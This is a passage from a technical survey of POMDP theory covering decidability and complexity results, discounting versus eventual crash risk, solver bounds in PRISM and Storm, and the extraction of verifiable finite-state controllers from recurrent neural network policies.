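Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol prove that positive and almost-sure parity are decidable and EXPTIME-complete when the policy must be a finite-state controller. With $n$ states and $d$ priorities, if any finite-state controller works, then one with $2^{3dn}$ nodes does. For ten states and two priorities, that is $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$ nodes. Some POMDPs need exponentially many nodes even for almost-sure reachability.

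Such a controller sometimes needs to remember more than the support. Chatterjee and Chmelík give a counterexample with six states that look alike, two of which the agent should eventually stop visiting. All six remain possible forever, so a policy based only on the support must always play $a$, always play $b$, or always mix them with the same probabilities. Under any of these policies, the agent keeps returning to the two bad states. If it alternates between $a$ and $b$, which takes only two memory nodes, it eventually stops visiting them with probability 1.

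The decision procedure for long-run average rewards relies on shrinking an arbitrary successful controller, meaning one whose average reward is 1 with probability 1. Each node has a record of which states are possible, from which states the controller is still certain to succeed, which states recur forever, and which actions it may choose. Nodes with the same record can be merged into one that chooses uniformly among all their actions. The merged controller still succeeds, and it has at most $2^{3n+m}$ nodes for $n$ states and $m$ actions. If the average only has to exceed some lower threshold, the problem is undecidable even for finite-state controllers.

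Limit-sure reachability, the problem of deciding whether the reachability value is 1, remains undecidable when policies are restricted to finite memory. Fijalkow and colleagues observe that a finite-state controller can copy any policy for enough steps to come close to its probability of reaching the target, and then do anything. Finite-state controllers therefore have the same reachability value as policies with unlimited memory.

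The problem becomes decidable if the number of memory nodes is fixed in advance. Asadi and colleagues prove that limit-sure reachability is then NP-complete. Their proof gives each action a rank, and a policy plays an action of rank $k$ with probability proportional to $\varepsilon^k$. For the machine that has to warm up, waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. If the agent commits with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, it succeeds with probability

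$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is 0.980 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The ranks are short enough to write down, and an algorithm can check them in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. By comparison, deciding whether a policy with fixed memory exceeds a given threshold is ETR-complete.

Trying one node, then two, and so on doesn't solve the general value-1 problem, because the search never ends if no fixed number of nodes is enough.

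### Approximating the best safety probability

No algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target in every POMDP. However, Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* that an algorithm can approximate, to any desired accuracy, the highest probability of avoiding a bad state forever.

As an upper bound, the algorithm can again use the highest probability of staying safe for $k$ steps, for increasing $k$. For the lower bound, it first finds every support (set of possible states) from which some policy is certain to stay safe. When a belief gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its probability to such a set, the algorithm stops exploring and counts the belief as safe, which adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$. From any other belief, every policy has at least some fixed positive probability of reaching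 the bad state within $2^{n+1}$ steps. The probability that a run remains undecided therefore goes to zero, and the bounds converge.

Suppose a pump is equally likely to be sound or defective. A sound pump never fails, and a defective one fails each day with probability 1/2. However long the pump runs without failing, the belief support still includes the defective state. But after seven days without failure, the pump is sound with probability $128/129 \approx 0.992$, so if $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm can stop there. The pump survives seven days with probability 0.504, of which 0.5 comes from the case where it is sound, so the value is between 0.5 and 0.504.

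The fixed probability in the proof can be extremely small. It is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\min(\nu, \varepsilon/n)^{2^{n+1}},$$

where $\nu$ is the smallest positive transition probability. For three states, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm stops, but not that it does so within a useful time.

This result is consistent with the earlier one because the *highest* probability of avoiding Crash is 1 minus the *lowest* probability of reaching it. A designer who wants to know how safe the best policy can be can use an algorithm to approximate the answer. The inspector who wants to know how dangerous the worst policy can be needs the highest probability of reaching Crash, which no algorithm can approximate in general.

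The difference comes from what the agent can gain by delaying. An agent trying to avoid Crash keeps running a risk until it is nearly certain to be safe. An agent trying to reach a target may benefit from delaying the outcome, as in the amplified automaton, where longer rounds improve the odds of acceptance but almost never end in acceptance or rejection. If every policy were certain to end in either Goal or Crash, the highest probability of reaching Goal would equal the highest probability of avoiding Crash, and an algorithm could approximate both. The amplified automaton doesn't meet this condition because the agent can play forever without being accepted or rejected.

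Bertrand and colleagues note that it remains undecidable whether the best policy's probability of staying safe exceeds an exact threshold. Approximating that probability can settle whether it is above 0.95, for example, only if the true value isn't exactly 0.95.

### POMDPs that reveal their state

Another approach is to restrict the POMDPs instead of the question. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability 1. An example is a system that keeps resetting at random and signals each reset. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every transition has a positive probability of revealing the new state. Whenever the agent knows its state, the support of its belief determines the belief exactly, so uncertainty can't build up forever. However, some weakly revealing POMDPs with $n+2$ states need at least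 $2^n - 1$ steps before the first revelation.

For strongly revealing POMDPs, almost-sure parity is EXPTIME-complete, even with unlimited memory. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) adds that limit-sure and almost-sure parity coincide in this class, and that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of satisfying a parity objective. The machine that has to warm up illustrates why the two coincide. If an indicator showed the machine's true condition on 1 per cent of steps, the agent could wait until it showed "warm" and then commit, succeeding with probability 1.

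Belly and colleagues also compared their exact algorithm with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods on a small revealing POMDP. None of the learned policies matched the exact algorithm. The comparison is weak evidence of what learning can achieve, because training lasted only 10,000 steps and used mostly default settings.

### POMDPs that never lose information

In 2026, Fijalkow and colleagues introduced posterior-deterministic POMDPs and proved that an algorithm can approximate their reachability value to any accuracy. In these POMDPs, the current state, action and observation together determine the next state, so for each $q$, $a$ and $o$ there is at most one $q'$ with $\mathbf{T}(o, q' \mid q, a) > 0$. The observation may still be random, but an agent that knows its current state will know every later state, and the number of states in the support of its belief never grows.

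The vehicle with the uncertain brakes is in this class, because its brakes never change and it observes its position. The machine that has to warm up falls outside the class, because it may or may not warm up at a given step, and no observation shows which happened. The automata in the undecidability proof also have random, unobserved state changes, which is how they store strings in the belief.

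A standard example is the Tiger problem, in a version where opening a door ends the game. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent wants to open the other. The agent can listen as often as it likes before choosing, and each sound comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. If it listens until one side leads by three sounds and then opens the other door, it chooses correctly with probability $0.85^3/(0.85^3 + 0.15^3) \approx 0.995$. Waiting for a larger lead brings this probability closer to 1, so the value is 1, although no policy attains it. The support of the agent's belief contains both positions of the tiger for as long as the agent listens, so a plain search through the tree of possible beliefs would never finish.

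The algorithm searches this tree but treats support end components specially. These are the end components of the belief-support MDP, so inside one the agent can keep moving among the same supports forever. Listening in the Tiger problem forms such a component, with a single support. The algorithm's next step depends on whether observations inside the component help tell its states apart.

If they do, the agent can stay until it is almost certain which group of indistinguishable states it is in. Staying does not lower the value it can achieve, because it can always return to the same support and no possible state drops out along the way. The algorithm therefore splits the belief into these groups and adds up their values, weighted by their probabilities. In the Tiger problem, each position has probability 1/2 and value 1 once the agent knows it, so the total is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12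 \cdot 1 = 1$.

If the observations don't help, only finitely many beliefs can occur inside the component, so the algorithm tries every way of leaving from each of them. In the Tiger problem, if sounds came from either side with probability 0.5, listening would be useless and the best exit would be to open a door at random, with value 0.5. If they came from the tiger's side with probability 0.501, the value would again be 1, since enough listening would locate the tiger. A tiny change in the model can thus make the value jump, even in this well-behaved class.

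A third rule handles states whose probability keeps falling but never reaches zero, like the defect in the pump. The algorithm removes any state with probability below $\varepsilon/(2n)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $n$ the number of states. Each split or removal shrinks the support, so at most $n-1$ of them can occur along any branch.

The tree may have to be doubly exponentially deep, which makes its size triply exponential. The algorithm therefore runs in triply exponential time (3EXPTIME), which may grow like $2^{2^{2^n}}$, or about $10^{77}$ for $n = 3$. Fijalkow and colleagues don't know of a matching lower bound, so a much faster algorithm may exist.

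## What do discounting and finite horizons make computable?

Discounting makes it possible to approximate the value of every POMDP, because rewards far in the future count for almost nothing. A finite horizon also helps, because it leaves only finitely many plans to compare. But the computation can still take a lot of time or memory in both cases, and a discounted value can be a poor measure of safety.

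### Cutting off the distant future

If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, all the rewards after the first $H$ steps together contribute at most

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \gamma^{H+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

An algorithm can therefore find the best plan for $H$ steps and ignore later rewards. An agent that follows this plan and then acts arbitrarily comes within $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. For an error of 0.01, $H$ must be at least 66 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 if $\gamma = 0.99$. Each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 22 more steps in the first case and 229 in the second.

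With two actions and two observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by four. The search tree has $4^{66}$ leaves for $\gamma = 0.9$, or about $5 \times 10^{39}$, and for $\gamma = 0.99$ the number of leaves has 553 digits. For a fixed discount factor and a fixed error, $H$ doesn't depend on the model, so this search technically takes polynomial time, but for $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound contains the product of the number of actions and the number of observations, raised to the 66th power.

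If the horizon grows with the number of states, the threshold problem is PSPACE-complete. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best finite-horizon value only if P = PSPACE. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) considers an agent that has to do well from each of $n$ possible starting states. The agent may need to randomise, but only between at most $n$ deterministic policies. In this setting, the exact and approximate threshold problems are both PSPACE-complete.

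### Approximate values and exact thresholds

Although an algorithm can approximate the discounted value to any stated error, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it exceeds an exact threshold. A small change to the probabilistic automata of the undecidability proof shows why. Suppose the agent, which observes nothing, may stop at any time. On stopping it receives $1-\lambda$ if the automaton is in an accepting state and $-\lambda$ otherwise. If it stops after a word of $m$ letters with acceptance probability $p$, its expected discounted reward is

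$$\gamma^m\big[p(1-\lambda) - (1-p)\lambda\big] = \gamma^m (p - \lambda).$$

If the agent never stops, it receives 0. The best value is therefore positive if some word has an acceptance probability above $\lambda$, and exactly 0 if none does. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would decide PFA emptiness, which is undecidable. The argument doesn't need negative rewards, because adding $\lambda$ to the reward at every step raises every policy's total by the same amount. *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata* (2017) observes that the original proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon also needs only non-negative rewards.

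Discounting shrinks the difference between the two cases but doesn't remove it. The two-letter match from the earlier example has an acceptance probability 1/32,768 above the cutpoint, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ it is worth about 0.000025. An approximation with an error of 0.01 doesn't have to distinguish this from 0. Amplification doesn't restore the difference, because the number of rounds the amplified automaton needs may have thousands of digits, and a reward that late has practically no weight.

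As with the probability of staying safe, approximating the value answers the threshold question unless the value equals the threshold exactly. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if the value is *at least* the threshold. The construction above doesn't resolve this, because its value is always at least 0.

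The truncation argument shows that a policy within a stated absolute error of optimal can be computed for a discounted POMDP. If "near-optimal" means within such an error, the 1999 survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* is wrong to state that finding even near-optimal policies for discounted POMDPs is undecidable. The survey cites Madani and colleagues, whose abstract says their results also apply to approximation. Its statement would be right for undiscounted total reward or average reward. *Nonapproximability Results* proves it for average reward and makes no such claim about general policies under discounting.

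The statement also holds for relative error if rewards may be negative. An algorithm whose answer was always between half and twice the true value would have to return 0 exactly when the value is 0, so it would decide the stopping problem above. With non-negative rewards, relative approximation is possible. The value is 0 only if the agent can't reach any reward, which a graph search can check. Otherwise, a program can narrow its bounds on the value until the lower one is positive and close enough to the upper one.

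### Value functions made of linear pieces

Practical solvers avoid searching most of the tree by using the shape of the value function. For a fixed plan, let $\alpha(q)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $q$. The plan's expected discounted reward from a belief $\mathbf{b}$ is then $\sum_q \mathbf{b}(q)\alpha(q)$, which is linear in $\mathbf{b}$. Each plan gives one such linear function, and the best value at a belief for a given horizon is the maximum over these functions.

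Suppose the robot at one of two locked doors earns 1 for opening the door, and the wrong key jams the lock for good. It can also spend one step looking at the lock, which reveals the door. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let $p$ be the probability that it is at door 1. Using key 1 is worth $p$, using key 2 is worth $1-p$, and looking first is worth 0.9. The value function is

$$V(p) = \max\{p,\; 1-p,\; 0.9\},$$

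so the robot should look first unless it is already at least 90 per cent sure.

Most problems need far more pieces to represent the value function. With two actions and two observations, there may be 2 pieces after one step, 8 after two, 128 after three, 32,768 after four and more than two billion after five. A solver can discard any piece that is never the best, but finding those pieces takes time, and the number often still grows exponentially. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) reports that robots could easily update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

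Point-based value iteration keeps only the best piece at each belief in a chosen set. If the robot's solver uses only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, it keeps the pieces for the two keys and never finds the plan of looking first, so at $p = 0.5$ it computes a value of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the solver starts from a sufficiently low value, its result is a lower bound, because leaving out a piece cannot raise the maximum.

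The error depends on the largest distance $\delta_B$ from any belief to the nearest chosen one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. One round of updates adds an error of at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta_B}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards. The errors of earlier rounds shrink by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so dividing by $1-\gamma$ once more bounds the total. To guarantee an error of 0.01 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta_B$ has to be at most 0.0001. For ten states, that would take more than $10^{34}$ beliefs. The actual error can be much smaller than this bound. For the robot's solver with two beliefs, the bound is 100 and the actual error is 0.4. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) also points out that practical algorithms don't spread their beliefs evenly, which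 the analysis above would require.

### Searching where the bounds disagree

A solver that also computes an upper bound can measure its own error. The value function is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Upper bounds at a few beliefs therefore give upper bounds at all beliefs between them. The robot's value is at most 1 at $p = 0$ and at $p = 1$, so it is also at most 1 at $p = 0.5$, where the two keys give a lower bound of 0.5. One update at $p = 0.5$, which includes the option of looking first, brings both bounds to 0.9.

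*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather et al., 2024) describes how the solver HSVI2 chooses where to make such updates. From the initial belief, the solver follows the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is worse than its bound suggests, exploring it will lower the bound until another action takes its place. The solver then follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. At the end of each trial, it updates the bounds at the beliefs it has visited.

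A gap between the bounds at depth $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ when carried back to the start. For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the solver therefore ends a trial as soon as the gap is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this threshold exceeds 10, the largest possible total reward, at depth 66. The truncation argument gives the same depth, but a trial can end much sooner if the bounds are already close.

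### Discounted risk and eventual risk

Because discounted problems have such solvers, it is tempting to use them for safety too, by assigning a cost of 1 to a crash. Suppose a vehicle runs indefinitely and crashes with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted cost is

$$\frac{0.0001}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0099.$$

The vehicle crashes within 10,000 steps with probability 0.63, within 100,000 steps with probability above 0.9999, and eventually with probability 1, even though the risk looks like about 1 per cent.

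The discounted number is the probability of a crash during a mission that ends after each step with probability 0.01, and therefore lasts 100 steps on average. The answer 0.0099 is right if the vehicle's missions are like that. If $\gamma$ was only a convenient solver setting, the number describes a much shorter mission than the real one.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a second policy has a 2 per cent risk of a crash on the first step and none afterwards. Its discounted cost is 0.02, about twice that of the first policy, but its eventual crash risk is also only 0.02, compared with 1 for the first policy. A solver that minimises discounted cost would choose the first policy, even though it is certain to crash eventually.

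Ho and colleagues prove that discounting understates the highest reachability probability whenever reaching the target takes more than one step. If the agent needs $n$ steps to reach the target with probability $p$, the discounted value can be as low as $\gamma^n p$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a target the agent is certain to reach after 100 steps has a discounted value of 0.37. The solver's upper bound is then no longer valid for the undiscounted probability, and an inspector relies on this bound when the target is a crash.

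Raising $\gamma$ reduces the problem but increases computation time. For missions that average a million steps, $\gamma$ would be 0.999999, and the first vehicle's discounted cost would be a more realistic 0.99. Since a crash can happen only once, the discounted costs after step $H$ add up to at most $\gamma^H$, but getting this bound down to 0.01 requires looking about 4.6 million steps ahead. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the highest discounted value approaches the reachability value from below. No algorithm can calculate in general how close to 1 $\gamma$ must be, because such an algorithm could be used to approximate the reachability value of every POMDP, which no algorithm can do.

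### Bounds without discounting

The model checkers PRISM and Storm compute bounds on undiscounted probabilities and rewards directly. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM replaces the infinite set of beliefs with a finite grid. When maximising, it uses the grid to compute an upper bound on the value, then evaluates the resulting policy to obtain a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the user can choose a finer grid.

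A grid of resolution $\eta$ contains the beliefs whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/\eta$. With $\eta = 12$, the grid has 293,930 beliefs for 10 states and about 1.7 trillion for 50, although a program may need only some of them.

Storm starts from the initial belief and unfolds the beliefs that can follow it. At some point it makes a cut-off, which means it stops unfolding a belief and uses a known safe bound on its value instead. For a lower bound on a maximum, this can be the value of a simple policy that the agent could follow from that belief. Unlike PRISM, Storm can compute either the lower or the upper bound without the other.

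*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) compares PRISM and Storm on benchmarks. On a small grid model with an expected total to minimise, PRISM placed the value between 4.52 and 4.7. Storm found an upper bound of 4.78 in less than a second using cut-offs alone. Adding belief clipping, which simplifies beliefs by removing small amounts of probability, took 15.6 seconds and did not improve the bound. These results show that the agent can achieve an expected total below 5, but they don't establish whether it can achieve one below 4.6.

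*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) reports that neither the number of states nor the number of observations predicted how difficult a benchmark was. Several benchmarks had only finitely many reachable beliefs, so they could be treated as ordinary finite MDPs. In Storm, most of the computation went into storing beliefs and finding their neighbours on the grid rather than solving the resulting MDP.

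Ho and colleagues adapt heuristic search to undiscounted problems, where HSVI2 may revisit the same beliefs forever because the permitted gap between its bounds no longer grows with depth. Their algorithm stores beliefs in a graph to recognise those it has already visited, and regularly recomputes the upper bounds over the whole graph. It outperformed existing methods on almost all their benchmarks in both bound tightness and computation time. Ho and colleagues also prove that the lower bound converges to the optimum under certain conditions.

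For reachability, all these bounds are sound, but Fijalkow and colleagues note that the bounds from PRISM and Storm need not converge to the true value. Searching through longer plans can bring the lower bound as close to that value as desired, but no refinement of the tools could guarantee that the upper bound converges for every POMDP.

### Deadlines written in binary

Deadlines can require a lot of computation even when the agent sees the full state. A deadline of 1,000,000,000 steps takes only ten digits to write, but value iteration then needs a billion passes over the model. Its running time is exponential in the number of digits. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving finite-horizon MDPs is P-complete if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model, and left the general case open.

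*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in binary. No shortcut around value iteration's repeated passes can therefore run in polynomial time. This holds even if the agent's only goal is to reach a target before the deadline.

The problem is hard because the numbers can become very long. If a value halves at every step, it has a billion binary digits after a billion steps, so even a few states can hold an enormous amount of information. The proof uses these digits as memory, much as the agent in the undecidability proof stored strings in its belief. It translates an exponential-time computation into a program that updates a few huge counters, then translates that program into repeated additions and maxima. In the MDP, random outcomes produce the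 additions and the agent's choices produce the maxima.

The best action can depend on the number of steps left, as when the vehicle with three moves drove slowly once and then fast. Balaji and colleagues explain that an algorithm can evaluate a fixed, compact policy over $H$ steps in polynomial memory. If there were always a compact optimal policy, an algorithm could try every compact policy, and the whole problem would be in PSPACE. Unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, the optimal pattern of switches is sometimes too complicated for a compact policy to represent.

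Removing the deadline brings the MDP problem back to polynomial time, whereas in a POMDP it turns a decidable problem into an undecidable one.

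## How can a policy with learned memory be verified?

Searching for a good policy in a large POMDP takes so much computation that engineers often train a recurrent neural network to choose the actions instead. The network keeps a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, between steps. After each observation $z$, it computes a new hidden state $h' = f(h, z)$ and a probability for every action. Training adjusts $f$ until the actions yield high rewards, so the network learns what to remember. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists recurrent policies as one of the two settings that most clearly expose the limits of current verification methods.

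### Why the product is too large

A POMDP and a finite-state controller together form a finite Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in polynomial time. If a network replaces the controller, each state of the chain pairs a POMDP state with a hidden state of the network, and almost every history may lead to a new hidden state. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the chain is still finite, but a hidden state made of 32 numbers of 32 bits each can take $2^{1024}$ values.

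Suppose a network drives the vehicle with the uncertain brakes. Its hidden state is a single number $h$ that starts at 0, and each return to Start changes it to $(1+h)/2$. The network drives fast if $h$ is below 0.25 and slowly otherwise. After $n$ returns, $h$ is $1 - 2^{-n}$, so it never repeats, but the vehicle just drives fast once and slowly from then on, as it does with the two-node controller from earlier.

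Here we can prove that the network and the controller always agree, because once $h$ has reached 0.5 it never falls again. But no algorithm can settle such questions for all networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that it is undecidable whether two recurrent networks assign the same probabilities to all strings. The proof builds a network that simulates a given program and gives its two possible outputs equal probability for as long as the program runs. This network is equivalent to a trivial one exactly when the program never halts. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of its hidden state, much as the agent in the POMDP proof stored strings in its belief. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) extends the result to comparing a network with a probabilistic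 finite automaton.

Checking a given network policy is undecidable for the same reason. A network could simulate a program and take an action that leads to a crash only if the program halts. These arguments assume that the network uses numbers of unlimited precision. With fixed precision, an algorithm could in principle list all the hidden states, but there are far too many to do this in practice.

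### From a network to a controller

Extraction avoids the huge product by replacing the network with a small controller that imitates it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) divides the work into training the network, extracting the controller, evaluating it and improving it. The procedure can fail to find a suitable controller even if one exists, which is unavoidable when the underlying problem is undecidable.

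To extract a controller, a program runs the network in a simulator and records the histories. It sorts the hidden states into finitely many groups, which become the controller's nodes. For each node and observation, it works out which actions the network tends to choose and which node comes next. In the vehicle example, rounding $h$ to the nearest whole number (with 0.5 rounded up) gives the two nodes needed. A model checker then analyses the product of the controller and the POMDP. This product includes every history the controller can produce, even those that never occurred in the simulator. Poor sampling can therefore produce a bad controller, but it can't make the verification result wrong.

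The first study of this kind, *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), used memory designed by hand and a network that only chose actions. For example, the controller could change nodes when an observation repeated. The network was trained on runs of a policy that sees the full state. When the extracted controller failed the check, the model checker supplied a counterexample, a set of critical states from which a violation was too likely. A small linear program adjusted the action probabilities that led there, and new runs from the critical states were added to the training data.

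In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) took the memory from the network itself. They inserted a bottleneck that turns the hidden state into $B$ numbers, each $-1$, 0 or 1, so the controller has at most $3^B$ nodes. A failed check can now mean either that the controller has too few nodes or that the network needs more training. To tell which, the method measures how random the controller's choices are in the critical situations. Nearly uniform choices suggest that the network needs more training, so the method gives it more data. If the choices are far from uniform but wrong, the method adds nodes to the controller.

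In one example, an agent should reach a target with probability at least 0.9, but three states look alike to it. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. Because its choices aren't random, the method adds a node. The new controller alternates between up and down and meets the requirement.

The 2020 paper compares both ways of designing the memory against PRISM's POMDP solver. The policy should have a low expected cost in Maze and Grid, and a high probability of reaching a target without a collision in Navigation.

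| Problem | States | PRISM | Memory designed by hand | Memory taken from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(5) | 23 | 13.00 (4,111 s) | 14.40 (6 nodes, 68 s) | 13.29 (3 nodes, 160 s) |
| Maze(10) | 38 | out of memory | 100.21 (11 nodes, 158 s) | 23.02 (5 nodes, 210 s) |
| Grid(25) | 625 | out of memory | 531.05 (24 nodes, 622 s) | 35.32 (16 nodes, 6,514 s) |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (8 nodes, 80 s) | 0.92 (8 nodes, 160 s) |
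| Navigation(20) | 160,000 | out of memory | 0.96 (4 nodes, 7,068 s) | 0.98 (9 nodes, 8,173 s) |

Not all of the paper's own benchmarks support the abstract's claim that the results are within 2 per cent of optimal. On Maze(5), another solver found a policy with cost 12.04, and the extracted controller's cost is about 10 per cent higher. No solver finished on the larger problems, so how far the controllers are from the optimum there is unknown.

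### Controllers from deep reinforcement learning

Both of these studies trained the network on data from a solved MDP. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead trained the network by trial and error in a fast simulator of the POMDP (*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Their method, Lexpop, then extracts a controller from about a million recorded steps in one of two ways.

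One method is automata learning with an algorithm called Alergia. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree, where histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no difference in how the network behaved afterwards. If the network's behaviour corresponds to some finite controller, Alergia finds it in the limit of unlimited data. However, the user can't easily control how many nodes the resulting controller has.

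The other way is to train a second network, which the paper calls SIG, to imitate the first with a memory that can only be one of $N$ nodes. At each step it outputs a probability for each possible next node. Drawing a node at random would block the gradients needed for training, so training uses a smoothed version of the draw that gradually becomes sharper. Afterwards, a program queries the network once for every pair of node and observation and records the resulting controller. The user sets $N$ directly, whereas in the 2020 bottleneck each additional number triples the possible nodes. The controller may also move between nodes at random, which the product chain can handle.

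The baseline was SAYNT, a solver that combines partial exploration of beliefs with a search for controllers. SAYNT had 30 minutes per model, while Lexpop needed about 23 minutes for training and 2 to 8 for extraction on a laptop processor. In the table below, higher values are better, and the values for the last three models are probabilities of reaching a target. Lexpop's values are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

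| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller (verified) | SIG controller, 3 nodes (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6 nodes) | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5 nodes) | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 |
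| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6 nodes) | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 |

Lexpop clearly outperforms SAYNT on the five larger models, where SAYNT mostly falls back on a policy without memory. SAYNT does better on rocks-16, and the two perform about equally on maze-10. The verified values are only lower bounds on what the best policy can achieve.

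Training used a discount factor of 0.995, although the benchmarks have no discounting. A factor of 0.99 changed the best policy significantly, and 0.999 made learning unstable. Discounting during training can make the controller worse, but it does not affect the guarantee, because the model checker Storm evaluates the finished controller on the original, undiscounted objective.

### When the model itself is unknown

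An engineer may know only that the environment is one of several POMDPs. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) define a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. One of them is the true model throughout the run, but the agent isn't told which one. A controller's robust value is its value in the POMDP where it performs worst.

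In their example, an agent crosses a windy grid with an obstacle in one of three places. The agent can't see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its row. A controller optimised for one place averages at least one collision with the obstacle in at least one of the other two. A two-node controller that takes all three places into account uses its memory to work out where the obstacle is, and hits it with probability at most about 2 per cent in each case.

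The verification step groups transitions that several POMDPs share and searches the whole family for the POMDP in which the controller does worst, because checking thousands of POMDPs one at a time would take too long. RFPG, the algorithm of Galesloot and colleagues, improves the controller on that POMDP, looks for the new worst case, and repeats. Lexpop uses the same idea to train its network. It extracts a controller, finds the POMDP in which that controller does worst, adds that POMDP to the training set, and continues training.

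| Model | States | POMDPs in the family | RFPG | Lexpop with SIG | Average SIG nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 294.68 | 2.8 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −218.29 | 2.9 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 10.0 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −170.53 | 8.8 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 | 5.2 |

Each method had one hour. RFPG did better on the small models but much worse on the large ones, because each of its updates computes a gradient over the complete state space. This was so slow on the drone and moving-obstacle models that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict RFPG to a single memory node, so the lack of memory may explain part of the difference there. When they added random POMDPs to the training set instead of the worst ones, training on the drone model became unstable, and the controller's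 robust value fell far below the network's performance on its training POMDPs.

### Do small controllers suffice?

The single-POMDP results suggest that a few nodes are often enough. With three nodes, SIG came within 5 per cent of the network's simulated value on every model. On maze-10 it slightly outperformed a 20-node controller from Alergia. *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence without a neural network. It uses a variant of the automata-learning algorithm L\* to turn a policy stored as a table into a much smaller automaton, which sometimes performs better than the table.

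An agent doesn't have to remember everything it has learned about the world. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) calculates how much memory a policy needs to reproduce a given expert exactly. In one task, a robot reads one of up to 512 values from a display. The expert's grasp depends only on which quarter of the range the value is in, and its placement only on which half. The robot therefore needs two bits of memory, or four nodes, however many values there are. Networks trained to imitate the expert with a discrete memory ended up using about two bits.

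This calculation assumes a fixed expert, and a better policy might need more memory. The undecidability results imply that no computable function of the POMDP's size bounds the number of nodes needed to come close to the best reachability value.

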